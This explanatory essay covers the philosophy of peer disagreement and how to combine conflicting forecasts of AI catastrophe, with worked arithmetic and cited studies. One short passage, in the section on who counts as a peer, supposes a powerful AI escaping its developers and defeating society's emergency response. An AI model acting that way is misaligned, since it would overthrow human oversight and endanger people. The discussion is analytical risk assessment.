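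The result holds even if Nina's and Omar's mistakes aren't independent. If they had the same teachers, they will tend to be wrong about the same things and so disagree less often. When they do disagree, the chances are still even, because two people who are right equally often must also be right *alone* equally often.

It matters much more if one of them is the better judge. If Nina is right 80 percent of the time and Omar 60 percent, and their mistakes are independent, Nina is right in

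(0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 73%

of their disagreements. Omar should then put his chance of being wrong at 73 percent, so assuming 50 percent would flatter him.

### Why it isn't a starting credence

The 50 percent chance of being wrong applies only once two people disagree, and it is based on what you knew about them before you considered who argued better.

Two medical tests show how a 50 percent chance of being wrong differs from a starting credence. Suppose 1 percent of people have a disease, and each test gives the right result 90 percent of the time, whether or not the patient is ill. Out of 10,000 patients, the tests will give different results for about 1,800, of whom 18 are ill and 1,782 healthy. Each test is right for half of these patients, but the "ill" result is right for only 18 of them, or 1 percent. The two results cancel out, so the patient's chance of being ill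 is still the 1 percent it was before the tests.

In the same way, when two equally good judges reach opposite verdicts on a claim, its probability stays what it was before, which is 50 percent only if it started there. An optimist might say that an AI catastrophe, like the rare disease, started out far less likely than that, because all earlier predictions of extinction have failed. A pessimist can reply that the people predicting doom have already allowed for those failures, in which case counting them again would be a mistake.

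*Epistemic modesty* (2017) also raises the worry that if a single dissenter could lower confidence in any belief to 50 percent, the opinions of billions of people would be so overwhelming that no rational person could ever disagree with a consensus. But one dissenter has that effect only when there are no other opinions. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and each person is independently right 80 percent of the time. Each opinion then multiplies the odds of its answer by four. With one person on each side, each answer has a 50 percent chance of being right. With two against one, the majority has an 80 percent chance, and with nine against one, the odds in its favor are 65,536 to 1. An independent consensus would be overwhelming, but billions of people who learned something from the same few sources don't provide billions of independent opinions.

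### Elga's horse race

Nina can accept the arithmetic and still say that she has now studied the question and can see that Omar has made a mistake. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that she still shouldn't be more than 50 percent confident that she is right.

Elga imagines that you and a friend watch a race between two horses. You think Horse A won and she thinks Horse B did. Beforehand, you considered her as good a judge of races as you are. If you are now 70 percent confident that you are right, you have gained some evidence that you are the better judge merely by finding out that she disagrees with you.

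Suppose this happens at race after race, and you never learn the official results. After 100 disagreements, you would credit yourself with about 70 correct calls and become very confident that you were the better judge. Your friend could use the same reasoning to credit herself with 70, but at most one of you can be right in each disagreement, so you can't both have 70. Elga calls it absurd to conclude that you are the better judge in this way, even if you have judged the races better, because comparing your answers with hers gives you no evidence of it. Philosophers call this reasoning "bootstrapping". It is like testing your eyesight by looking at a wall and noting that it looks red. A similar argument shows that you shouldn't give your friend's opinion more weight than your own, so you should weigh the two equally.

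Elga's full rule is that your probability of being right should equal the one you would have given before thinking the issue through and hearing the other person's view, supposing that the two of you would disagree in these circumstances. Since "before" needn't mean an earlier time, someone who made up their mind about AI years before meeting an opponent can apply the rule by setting that reasoning aside and asking how reliable the two of them would otherwise seem.

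The circumstances can move the figure away from 50 percent. If you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, you might expect beforehand that she will be the mistaken one in 80 percent of your hot-weather disagreements. When one occurs, you should be 80 percent confident that she is mistaken. But the circumstances can't include the details of your own argument, because assessing those would mean thinking through the disputed issue again. So an optimist can't become more than 50 percent confident by pointing to a flaw in the pessimist's third step if they disagree about whether it is a flaw.

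The usefulness of this rule depends on how well you can judge who is a peer. Many philosophers define a peer as someone equally intelligent, honest and familiar with the evidence. Elga's definition is stricter, because you must think the two of you are equally likely to be mistaken if you disagree. Elga thinks people on opposite sides of a tangled political dispute seldom regard each other as peers in this sense, because each already believes the other is wrong about many related questions. That may be true of AI optimists and pessimists too.

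### Splitting the bill

*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) gives the best-known example of a disagreement between peers. Five people finish dinner and agree to add a 20 percent tip and split the bill evenly. You work out in your head that everyone owes $43, and your friend gets $45. The two of you have done this many times, and when you disagreed, she was right as often as you were. Neither of you is unusually tired or has drunk more wine, and neither feels more or less sure than usual. Christensen thinks you should become less confident in $43 and more confident in $45, until you consider them about equally likely.

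It is hard to disagree, partly because the friends have a record of who was right in their earlier disputes. Nobody has such a record for disputes about human extinction.

The chance is only roughly 50 percent because a bill has more than two possible answers, so both friends could be wrong. Suppose each is right 90 percent of the time, their mistakes are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. When they disagree, each has a 47 percent chance of being right, and there is a 5 percent chance that neither is. If each were right only 60 percent of the time, each would have a 37.5 percent chance of being right when they disagree, and both would be wrong in a quarter of their disagreements. So on a hard question with many possible answers, disagreement with even a peer can leave you with much more than a 50 percent chance of being wrong.

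In a more extreme version of the story, you calculate that your share of a modest dinner is $28, and your friend calculates $280. Elga thinks you may favour your own answer, because you would have said beforehand that you would probably be right in any dispute where your friend's answer struck you as insane. But if she finds your answer just as insane, and each of you has been wrong in about half of such disputes, your chance of being wrong is 50 percent again. Optimists and pessimists often find each other's numbers ridiculous, but that doesn't favour either side unless one has a better record in disputes of that kind.

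### Combining 0.12 percent and 20 percent

Forecasters usually give probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. Christensen describes two meteorologists with equally good records and the same data. One puts the chance of rain at 55 percent and the other at 45. Each should move towards the other, and if they meet halfway, they will both say 50.

Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, gives a similar example. Adam and Beatrice are peers who have shared all their reasons, but Adam is 80 percent confident that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40 percent confident. An outsider who knew only this would have no reason to favour either, so they should say 60 percent. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should also say 60 percent. Adam may feel that Beatrice has underrated the shape of the leaves, but the leaves already helped him reach 80 percent. If he moves back towards 80 percent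 because of them, he counts them twice.

Splitting the difference becomes less straightforward when one of the numbers is tiny. The 2023 collaboration ended with the median sceptic at 0.12 percent and the median concerned participant at 20. Suppose that two people with those forecasts accept each other as peers. The obvious method is to average the probabilities:

(0.12% + 20%) ÷ 2 = 10.06%.

They could also take the geometric mean of their odds, which is the square root of the product. A probability of 0.12 percent is odds of 1 to 832, and 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4. The square root of 832 × 4 is about 57.7, and odds of 1 to 57.7 are a probability of about 1.7 percent.

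| | Average of the probabilities | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Shared forecast | 10.06% | 1.7% |
| The sceptic goes up by | 9.9 points, to 84 times the old forecast | 1.6 points, to 14 times the old forecast |
| The concerned participant goes down by | 9.9 points, to half the old forecast | 18.3 points, to a twelfth of the old forecast |

Each method moves the two people equally, but on a different scale. Averaging the probabilities moves both by the same number of percentage points, while the geometric mean changes both people's odds by the same factor, about 14.4. The concerned participant could complain that the geometric mean moves them 18 points and the sceptic fewer than two. The sceptic could complain that averaging multiplies their estimate by 84 but only halves the concerned participant's.

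Lewis acknowledges that straight averaging isn't exactly right, but expects a more precise method to give effectively the same results. That holds for Adam and Beatrice, since the geometric mean of their odds gives 62 percent and averaging gives 60. For the two AI forecasters, however, averaging gives about six times the risk that the geometric mean of their odds does.

#### Which average is better?

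Averaging the probabilities makes sense if you think that one of the two people has read the evidence correctly and that each is equally likely to be the one who has. There is less reason to use the halfway point if both may have misread the evidence, one by being too relaxed and the other by being too worried.

The geometric mean of the forecasters' odds is a suitable average because evidence multiplies odds. Suppose both forecasters see evidence that should multiply their odds of catastrophe by ten. The sceptic goes to about 1.2 percent and the concerned participant to 71 percent, and the average of those probabilities is 36 percent. If they had averaged their probabilities first, at 10.06 percent, and then seen the evidence, they would have reached 53 percent. The geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 15 percent in either order.

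The geometric mean of the odds gives too much influence to anyone who names a tiny number. Claire, one of the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration, gave catastrophe a chance of 0.0000001 percent, or one in a billion. Combining that with 20 percent gives 0.0016 percent, or about one in 63,000, and a forecaster who said zero would bring the answer to zero whatever anyone else thought. Averaging the probabilities has the opposite fault, because it almost ignores differences between tiny numbers. If the other forecast is 20 percent, the average is almost exactly 10 percent whether the sceptic says one in a thousand or one in a billion.

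Neither method follows from the equal weight view. Elga says that the view doesn't in general call for simple averaging. Under the version for probabilities, your new credence should be the one you would have given the claim beforehand, supposing that you would arrive at one number and your peer at another. Weather forecasters could estimate that credence from their records. If it had rained on 3 percent of the days when one of them said 0.12 percent and the other said 20 percent, then 3 percent would be a sensible forecast for the next such day. AI forecasters have no such records for catastrophes, so they must choose a method partly by judgement.

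Whichever method they choose, any reasonable compromise will lie between 0.12 and 20 percent, so it will not be 50 percent. In yes-or-no terms, both forecasters would bet against a catastrophe. But they disagree about whether the risk is above 1 percent, and on that question each could accept a 50 percent chance of being wrong.

### Who has used a rule like this?

Geoffrey Hinton has come close to applying one to AI. In a question-and-answer session that METR published in June 2024, Hinton said he himself thought the existential risk was above 50 percent, but that his estimate would be about 10 to 20 percent if he took account of the opinions of everybody he knew. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies Yudkowsky's book, quotes the higher figure as a personal estimate but leaves out the lower one.

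Hinton doesn't seem to have used a formula. In *Godfather of AI* (2025), an interview for The Diary Of A CEO, he called the views of LeCun and Yudkowsky "extreme", said he would bet on something in between, and described his estimate of 10 to 20 percent as "just gut". If LeCun's number is 1 percent and Yudkowsky's is 95, averaging the probabilities gives 48 percent and taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 30 percent, both above Hinton's range. In September 2026, as Chivers reported, he told the BBC that a 10 percent risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate".

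Both of Hinton's numbers are useful. A colleague who wants to know how Hinton reads the evidence should use the higher one, because the lower one already includes other people's opinions, possibly the colleague's own. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner making a similar distinction. Sumner develops his own theories independently of the consensus, but says if economists like him were made dictator, they should carry out the policy the consensus favours.

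Scott Alexander gives equal weight to two groups instead of two people. In *My AI Opinions*, he estimates a 20 percent chance that, given the current level of safety work, the first AIs too powerful for humans to stop will want to eliminate humanity. Most specialists are more worried than he is, and he suspects this is because he doesn't understand their techniques well enough to see the flaws. Most ordinary people and most other AI experts are less worried. Alexander counts the two groups as about equally good evidence, so they cancel out like the two medical tests and leave his estimate unchanged.

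Deferring to experts can also leave a person with almost no opinion. *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, by a doctoral student who studies how to estimate these risks, puts the chance of human-level AI within 10 to 40 years somewhere between 5 and 95 percent. If it arrives, the chance of a permanent catastrophe might be anywhere from 0.1 to 95 percent. Multiplying these ranges gives an overall chance of catastrophe between 0.005 and about 90 percent. The student struggles to decide whose opinions to count. Safety researchers know the subject, but they chose it because they were worried, and many of the sceptics don't seem to have considered the arguments they reject. An independent expert who had clearly considered the other side would change the student's view a good deal, but another MIRI researcher who agreed with Yudkowsky would not.

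Lewis defends a much stronger rule, that your own conviction should count for no more than any one peer's, and for less than the opinions of people who know more. If they know far more than you do, you have little reason to consult your own judgement. The LessWrong entry *modest epistemology* distinguishes this kind of deference from humility, which only means expecting to make mistakes. It lists Robin Hanson as a defender of modesty and Yudkowsky as an opponent. Yudkowsky rejects the rule that would do most to lower his estimate of over 95 percent, so the estimate is consistent with his view of disagreement.

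Tyler Cowen uses a different argument to reach a chance of being wrong far above 50 percent. In the book *Stubborn Attachments*, which discusses politics and policy rather than AI in particular, Cowen imagines that your view has a 3 percent chance of being right and each of its many rivals has a 2 percent chance. Your view is the best available but is still 97 percent likely to be wrong. Cowen thinks you should act on it anyway, much as you might bet on the favourite to win baseball's World Series at the start of the season, but be tolerant of people who hold other views.

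## When is equal weight the wrong response?

Most philosophers agree that the friends who got $43 and $45 should both become much less sure of their answers. They disagree about how widely this applies. Defenders of the steadfast view think you may sometimes keep your credence when a peer disagrees, and the dispute about AI might be such a case, since nobody can check the answer on a calculator.

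### Does equal weight throw evidence away?

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2010) imagines two peers with the same evidence, which supports a credence of 20 percent in some claim. One reasons well and arrives at 20 percent, while the other reasons badly and arrives at 80 percent. If they split the difference, both end up at 50 percent, and the evidence they started with no longer affects the answer once they have compared numbers. Kelly finds it implausible that the person who reasoned well should have to move as far as the person who reasoned badly.

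Two careless people can also reinforce each other's errors. Suppose the evidence supports 30 percent confidence in a claim, but one person is 70 percent confident and the other 90. They repeat the same weak evidence to each other and settle on 80, which seems to be the right response on the equal weight view. Two pessimists or two optimists who had misread the same essays could confirm each other's views in this way.

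Kelly still thinks people should take a peer's disagreement into account, because it is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well they judged the original evidence. A mathematician who finds a genuine proof but hears from one colleague after another that it contains a mistake should become less confident, even though she is right. But a proof is very strong evidence, and one colleague's doubts shouldn't cancel it. On Kelly's "total evidence view", a reasonable credence depends on both the original evidence and people's judgments of it, and their relative weight varies from case to case.

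Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), calls Kelly's two peers Right and Wrong and defends the equal weight view in two ways. First, he says that following the view doesn't guarantee a fully rational credence. When Wrong moves from 80 to 50 percent, he responds properly to Right's disagreement, but his new credence falls short because he hasn't corrected his original mistake.

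Christensen's other defence is that your own opinion can't serve as a check on itself. Suppose you're in a drug trial and there's a 50 percent chance you took a pill that ruins your algebra without your noticing. You should doubt your answer to an algebra problem, but your pill gives a bystander working on the same problem no reason to doubt hers. In the same way, an outsider who reads the evidence correctly, and then hears that Right agrees and Wrong doesn't, should stay somewhat below 50 percent. Right has only Wrong to check herself against, so she should move closer to 50 percent than the outsider does.

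Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, doubts that this rescues equal weight. Even if Right ignores the fact that she reached 20 percent, she still has the evidence itself, and one dissenting opinion need not exactly balance it. Wrong should apparently move all the way to 20 percent, since both the evidence and Right's opinion support that figure. Yet hardly anyone thinks that one of the friends in the restaurant should simply adopt the other's answer.

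Kelly has the better account of what the evidence supports, but it is hard to use as advice because Right, the person who read the evidence correctly, doesn't know that she did. If someone told an optimist and a pessimist that only the one who had misread the evidence needed to change their view much, both would probably keep their views. Kelly accepts that people can't always tell when they have reasoned well, so he thinks even Right should change her view a little. He doesn't offer a general formula for how much.

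Kelly also thinks the same evidence may permit more than one reasonable credence. If 70 percent and 65 percent are both reasonable, it isn't obvious why two people who hold them should change their credences. Justin (2025) replies in *More Hope for Conciliationism* that the equal weight view should concern accuracy rather than rationality. Two people with different priors may both have reasoned perfectly, but if one says AI will cause a catastrophe and the other says it won't, one of them is wrong.

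### Judging the other person without begging the question

Christensen, like Elga, thinks you should set aside your own reasoning about a question when you judge how much weight to give someone else's opinion on it. He calls this requirement Independence. Without a rule like this, you could reason that the answer is $43, so your friend must have made a mistake and you can ignore her. A beginner could dismiss a roomful of experts in the same way.

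The requirement covers the steps of an argument as well as its conclusion. If you calculated that each share was $42.87 before rounding up, you can't use that figure to dismiss your friend's answer of $45. But if she accepts $42.87 and still says $45, you can, because the figure isn't in dispute. An optimist and a pessimist could likewise go through their arguments together and judge each other by the steps they both accept.

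Independence also lets you use facts about how you reached your answer. Suppose you did the sum on paper, checked it several ways on a reliable calculator, and got $43 every time. Your friend seemed to do the same but got $45. Most people would keep their answer, and Christensen thinks that is reasonable. Two people who check that carefully almost never disagree, so if they do, one of them is probably joking, drunk or badly confused. You can rule out most of those explanations more easily for yourself than for her. Independence allows this reasoning because it doesn't rely on the disputed sum, and you could have worked it out before the bill arrived. It is little help with AI, because careful, sober people often disagree about AI.

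Suppose Rory has just read an article about the Black Death when Max, who normally knows as much common history as she does, says the plague never happened. Under a strict version of Independence, she might have to set aside everything she knows about it. Justin prefers a narrower requirement, under which she sets aside only the kind of knowledge on which she and Max are equals. She can then rely on the article, because it goes beyond common knowledge.

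Justin admits that this may give the wrong answer if Max has read the article too. Rory should surely go on believing in the Black Death whatever Max has read, and Christensen's explanation that Max is probably joking seems more natural. But the narrower rule is useful for AI, because it gives a researcher with unpublished experimental results a good reason to resist an outsider who knows only the public arguments. The researcher loses that reason if the outsider studies the same results and still disagrees.

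### Does the view defeat itself?

Able philosophers disagree about the equal weight view, so anyone who accepts it seems obliged to doubt it. In Weatherson's example, Apollo, a recent convert to the view, thinks an injured baseball star has a 70 percent chance of playing. His equally knowledgeable friend Telemachus says 30 percent, so Apollo moves to 50. But Telemachus and one other friend reject the equal weight view, while Apollo and another friend accept it. The view therefore implies that Apollo should be only 50 percent confident that he should have moved to 50.

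Apollo could compromise again and settle on 60 percent, halfway between staying at 70 and moving to 50. Weatherson objects that Apollo's opponents reject this compromise too. If Apollo gives their view equal weight at each round, his confidence in the rule falls to 25 percent, then to 12.5, and eventually to almost zero. An optimist at 2 percent who met a pessimist at 50 would first move to 26 percent, then fall back to 14, 8 and 5 percent as doubts about the rule grew.

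The slide is less worrying than it looks, because opponents who reject the compromise are repeating what they said about the original rule, and Apollo shouldn't count the same opinion again at every round. He still has to count it once, which is enough to move the optimist from 26 percent to 14 percent. Weatherson later concluded that his argument undermines one possible reason for accepting the equal weight view rather than the view itself.

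Elga (2007), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that a rule to compromise in every disagreement can produce incoherent advice. He proposes compromising on most subjects but not on how to handle disagreement. To show that this exception isn't special pleading, he compares it to *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that rates products. If it also rated consumer magazines, it would have to rank itself first, because it can't consistently recommend one toaster while saying that a magazine recommending a different toaster gives better advice.

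Weatherson thinks this exemption applies to the wrong belief. Suppose a basket contains two apples and two oranges. One person counts four pieces of fruit and another counts five, while two philosophers argue about how the counters should respond to each other. Under Elga's proposal, the person who correctly counted four should become less confident, but the philosopher with the correct theory shouldn't. Yet philosophers make mistakes about difficult theories far more often than people miscount four pieces of fruit.

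Justin answers a recent version of the charge by the philosopher Jonathan Dixon, who sees "no hope" for views like this one. Dixon assumes that people who disagree must suspend judgement. If they average their credences instead, the view can survive some opposition. For example, if eight philosophers give the view a credence of 80 percent and two give it 10 percent, the average is 66 percent. But this requires mostly sympathetic peers, and Justin reports that philosophers' response to the view has been largely negative.

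### When the order of events changes the answer

Averaging two forecasts before new evidence arrives can give a different answer from averaging them afterwards, as the example of the two AI forecasters showed. *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity* (Wilson 2009) uses this as an objection to the equal weight view. Two peers know that a coin is either fair or biased so that it always lands heads. One puts the chance that it is biased at 80 percent, and the other at 20 percent. The coin then lands heads on one toss, which doubles the odds that it is biased.

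| What they do first | After the first step | After both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average, then see the toss | 50% each | 66.7% |
| See the toss, then average | 88.9% and 33.3% | 61.1% |

Two people have the same information whether they average their opinions before or after taking new evidence into account, so it is hard to see why the order should matter. Sometimes there is no order to follow. Wilson imagines two people who disagree about whether they disagree about more than one thing. When they compare answers, they learn each other's opinion and discover a disagreement at the same moment, so they can't tell whether to average before or after taking that discovery into account.

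Wilson's result counts against averaging probabilities, but not against taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 66.7 percent in either order. Wilson thinks Elga is committed to averaging because Elga offers no other method for peers. But Christensen, in *Disagreement as Evidence*, denies that equal weight always means splitting the difference. Suppose a doctor is 97 percent confident about a dose, and a colleague who worked it out independently is 96 percent confident. The doctor should become more than 97 percent confident, because the colleague has confirmed the answer. No kind of average gives that result, since an average always lies between the two numbers. Equal weight therefore survives Wilson's objection, but it doesn't provide a simple rule for combining two probabilities.

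### Disputes that are tangled together

The equal weight view seems to leave people with few opinions about anything controversial. McGlynn (2007) describes this as a worry about "spineless suspension of judgment". Elga answers that people in tangled disputes seldom regard each other as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about whether abortion is wrong, and about many related moral, religious and factual questions. Ann admires Beth's intelligence and education. But if Ann sets aside her views on all these questions, Elga thinks, she has no opinion left about how reliable Beth is on abortion, and therefore no reason to give Beth equal weight.

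The philosopher Hilary Kornblith isn't convinced, because Ann still knows that Beth is honest, intelligent and familiar with the arguments. If Ann thinks people find the right answer mainly through those qualities, she does have some basis for judging Beth's reliability. Christensen suggests that you should change your view to the extent that you have good independent reasons to think the other person equally reliable, so the change should shrink gradually as the dispute widens. If a stranger disputes almost everything you believe, you have hardly any such reasons, so you needn't change your view much.

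Repeated disagreement can even justify trusting yourself more. Christensen imagines that 99 percent of almanacs get 98 percent of their facts right, and the rest get only 1 percent right. You know yours came from a reliable publisher, but you know nothing about a stranger's. If you compare them on several unrelated yes-or-no questions and they conflict every time, the stranger's is probably one of the bad almanacs.

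| Questions compared | The stranger's almanac is a bad one | Yours is right about the first question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 86% | 93% |
| 3 | 99% | 99.7% |

Disagreeing with someone on one question should greatly lower your confidence, but disagreeing on three should restore it, because repeated disagreements suggest that the other person has bad judgement. The calculation assumes that the questions are unrelated, and in the AI dispute they aren't. Four of the seven contradictions between LeCun and Yampolskiy depended on a single forecast about how AI will develop. An optimist who thought a pessimist was wrong about all four would have found only one disagreement, rather than four signs of bad judgement.

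AI optimists and pessimists are only partly in Ann and Beth's position. Like Ann and Beth, they disagree about many connected things, including whether to trust long theoretical arguments. But the two groups in the 2023 collaboration had similar median forecasts for AI's abilities by 2100 and its dangers over the next thousand years, and they had spent weeks reading one another's reasoning on dozens of questions. This gives them plenty of shared ground for judging each other's care and honesty, and some for judging each other's skill.

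Both sides can use this excuse, if it works at all. A pessimist can say that the optimist is wrong about too many related things to count as a peer, and the optimist can say the same about the pessimist. Since the excuse is equally good for someone at 0.1 percent and someone at 90 percent, it can't support either number. It lets them keep disagreeing, but at least one of them will still be badly wrong. It also doesn't help a minister who has to choose a policy and hasn't taken a side.

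### Who is a peer on AI?

Safety researchers know more about how AI systems behave and fail, while superforecasters have proved more reliable on short-range questions about world events. By Justin's definition, two people can still be peers if they are equally likely to be right overall, even if one has more evidence and the other better judgement. But somebody has to decide how these advantages compare, and Kelly notes that track records are much easier to find for weather forecasts than for metaphysics. Forecasts of human extinction are closer to metaphysics in this respect.

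It may be easier to decide who knows more about each part of the question than about the whole question. Suppose a safety researcher gives a 40 percent chance that developers will lose control of a very powerful AI, and a 60 percent chance that this would lead to catastrophe. A forecaster puts the same chances at 5 and 10 percent.

| Method | Chance of catastrophe by this route |
|---|---|
| Researcher alone | 40% × 60% = 24% |
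| Forecaster alone | 5% × 10% = 0.5% |
| Average of their final answers | 12.25% |
| Researcher's figure for losing control, forecaster's for what follows | 40% × 10% = 4% |

The last method makes sense if studying AI models helps most with the first part and knowing how societies cope with emergencies helps most with the second. The researcher may object that the parts are connected, because an AI capable enough to escape its developers may also be capable enough to defeat the emergency response, and the forecaster's 10 percent may not allow for that. They would then have to agree on what kind of AI they were imagining before they combined their figures. This is slower than averaging two final answers, but it gives each person a reason to defer that doesn't depend on deciding who is cleverer.

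### Why counting heads can mislead

Suppose again that two answers start out equally likely and that each person is independently right 80 percent of the time, so each opinion multiplies the odds of its answer by four. If three people disagree with you, the odds that you are right are

4 ÷ (4 × 4 × 4) = 1 ÷ 16,

which is a probability of about 6 percent. But if the three copied their answer from one source that is right 80 percent of the time, they count as one opinion, and you are back at 50 percent.

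Often you won't know whether the dissenters copied one another. If you thought beforehand that copying and independence were equally likely, their agreement is evidence that they copied, because copying guarantees agreement and independent thinking doesn't. It raises the chance that they copied to about 75 percent and leaves you with a 39 percent chance of being right. Three dissenters who may have copied one another should therefore lower your confidence much less than three who certainly didn't.

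Kelly borrows a real example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. The students had learned their views from impressive teachers, so a hundred of them added much less evidence than a hundred people who had each worked it out alone. They may still have been right to follow their teachers, who perhaps understood the arguments better, but counting every student as well as the teacher would count the teacher's opinion many times.

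People can also duplicate one another's opinions without ever meeting. Kelly credits the philosopher Hartry Field with the point that if you know two people will respond to some evidence in the same way, their two answers count as only one. In the AI dispute, many safety researchers have read the same essays, and many superforecasters start from the same rule that the world usually changes slowly. So if 500 experts in a survey call the risk small, or large, that is weaker evidence than 500 separate investigations would be. How much weaker depends on where the experts got their views, which surveys rarely record.

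### Lewis against Yudkowsky

Gregory Lewis defends a modesty that gives your own conviction no more weight than any one peer's. Yudkowsky attacks this sort of modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book about when an outsider can expect to do better than the experts. He thinks that depends on whether anyone gains by being right. Amateurs shouldn't expect to beat the stock market, because anyone who spots a wrong price can make money by correcting it. But the people running Japan's central bank had little to gain personally from a better policy. Yudkowsky sided with economists who said that the bank was creating too little money, and he felt vindicated when it changed course and the economy improved.

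Yudkowsky also thinks modesty distracts people from the question they are trying to answer. Someone who is wondering whether they are clever enough to question a central bank isn't thinking about interest rates. This is a reasonable complaint about how people spend their time, but it doesn't show what they should believe once they have finished thinking.

A defender of modesty can reply that nearly everyone who rejects a consensus believes they have found one of the exceptions. One success chosen afterwards doesn't show how often such people are right. To find out, we would need a list of every time a confident outsider thought the experts were badly motivated, including the times the outsider was wrong. The Japanese case is also an odd example of defying experts, since Yudkowsky was choosing between two groups of them.

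His test doesn't clearly help him on AI either. People make money by predicting share prices correctly, but nobody will be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction. That is a reason not to defer too readily to a reassuring consensus about p(doom), and an equally good reason to be careful about agreement among people who expect disaster, whose friends and employers may reward them for worrying. Lewis's rule is safer for someone who has no evidence of being an exception, provided they count independent opinions rather than the number of people who agree.

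### Arguing for a view you only half believe

If everyone followed Lewis's rule and reported only the result, the group could lose much of what its members know. Suppose 101 people are each right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If they all write down their answers before hearing anyone else's, the majority is almost certain to be right. Now suppose they speak in turn, and each takes the earlier answers into account. If the first two speakers agree, the third should join them even if the third's own reasoning points the other way, because two opinions outweigh one. Everyone after that should do the same, so the other 99 people's reasoning adds nothing to the group's answer.

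If the first two speakers disagree, their opinions cancel out and the next two are in the same position. (This assumes that a speaker who is evenly torn reports their own answer.) The first pair to agree is right with probability

0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04) = 94%,

and a much larger group would hardly do better. Everyone has behaved reasonably, but the group is now wrong about 6 percent of the time instead of almost never.

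Lewis's remedy is to keep two separate credences, one from your own reasoning and one that also takes account of other people's opinions. The first is for groups that are collecting opinions, and the second is for decisions you make alone. The sceptic in the 2023 collaboration who doubled a forecast because other people's were higher may have improved it, but anyone who then treated the new number as an independent opinion would have counted some of the others' opinions twice.

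A group also benefits when some members keep working on ideas they think are probably wrong. Say ten researchers give one explanation a 70 percent chance of being correct and its only rival 30 percent, and five people are enough to test either one. If all ten work on the favourite, they have a 30 percent chance of finding nothing. If five work on each, the group will find the right explanation, although the five working on the rival expect to fail. Similarly, a researcher who has lowered their estimate of the chance of some route to an AI catastrophe from 50 percent to 10 can still spend years looking for evidence of it, and an optimist who has raised theirs to 10 can still look for flaws in the case.

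This only works if other people know what they are hearing. A lawyer can argue for a client without misleading the jury, because everyone knows what lawyers are paid to do. Viewers don't have the same warning when a researcher says "50 percent" on television but would bet at 10 percent. It would be better to give both numbers, as Hinton has done, and say which one already includes other people's opinions.

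## Does assuming you may be wrong improve judgement?

People who assume their first estimate is wrong, make a second one, and average the two become slightly more accurate on questions such as when a historical event took place. Asking another person helps more, though most people give that person's answer too little weight. Nobody can run these experiments on human extinction, so their value to AI forecasters depends on how well the results apply to that question.

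### Arguing with yourself

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students at the University of Basel to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity, and then to date them again. Before answering again, 50 of the students had to assume that their first answer was off the mark, think of reasons why, and decide whether it was probably too high or too low. The other 51 simply estimated again.

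Herzog and Hertwig compared the average of each student's two estimates with the first estimate alone. They also calculated how much students in the first group would have gained from averaging their first estimate with another student's.

| Source of the second estimate | Gain in accuracy | Pairs of estimates on opposite sides of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, answering again | 0.3% | 7.9% |
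| Same person, assuming the first answer is wrong | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another person | 7.1% | 17.6% |

The students' first estimates were off by about 131 years on average, so a 4.1 percent gain is only about five years. Still, arguing with themselves gave them more than half the benefit of asking someone else.

The last column of the table helps explain the gains. In *Intuitions about combining opinions*, Larrick and Soll (2006) say that two estimates "bracket" the truth when one is too high and the other too low. If an event happened in 1700 and you first guess 1710, your two guesses bracket the truth if the second is earlier than 1700.

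- If your second guess is 1680, the two guesses bracket the truth. Their average is 1695, which is only five years out, although the guesses were ten and 20 years out.
- If your second guess is 1720, both guesses are too late. Their average is 1715, which is 15 years out and worse than your first guess.

A bad second guess can therefore be useful if it is wrong in the other direction. In this example, averaging improves on 1710 whenever the second guess falls between 1670 and 1710, so the second guess can be almost three times as far from the true value as the first. But averaging can also make an estimate worse. Of the 50 students who assumed they were wrong, 36 became more accurate and 12 became less accurate.

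It is less certain that the instruction to assume an error caused the improvement. Herzog and Hertwig took each student's median gain over the 40 questions. Anyone who repeats their first answer to more than half the questions has a median gain of zero, even if their other second guesses were useful. People who are free to repeat their answers often do. Critics found that the instruction's advantage disappeared when they used measures that don't depend on how often people repeat an answer. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) replied that people gained from averaging their own estimates in several other experiments. Those experiments support making a second estimate, but they don't show that people need to assume the first one is wrong.

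Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people eight general knowledge questions, then unexpectedly asked them for a second, different guess. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and the benefit was larger for people who made the second guess three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) published their plan in advance and repeated the experiment in *Measuring the crowd within again*. Zwaan (2014) pointed out that their participants, Flemish psychology students, were a less varied group than the original one. The average was again more accurate than the separate guesses, both immediately and after three weeks. But researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is and when it occurs, according to *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, a 2024 experiment.

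People also have to average their two answers to get the benefit, and they may instead pick whichever feels better. In *Think Twice and Then* (2014), Herzog and Hertwig found that people were more likely to combine their two estimates if they had been trying to contradict themselves.

### "Be fair" and "consider the opposite"

Disputes about AI are more heated than disputes about dates, and people in such disputes often judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested two ways to reduce this bias. In the first experiment, students who supported or opposed the death penalty read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. The researchers asked some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to consider, at each step, whether they would have rated the study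 the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

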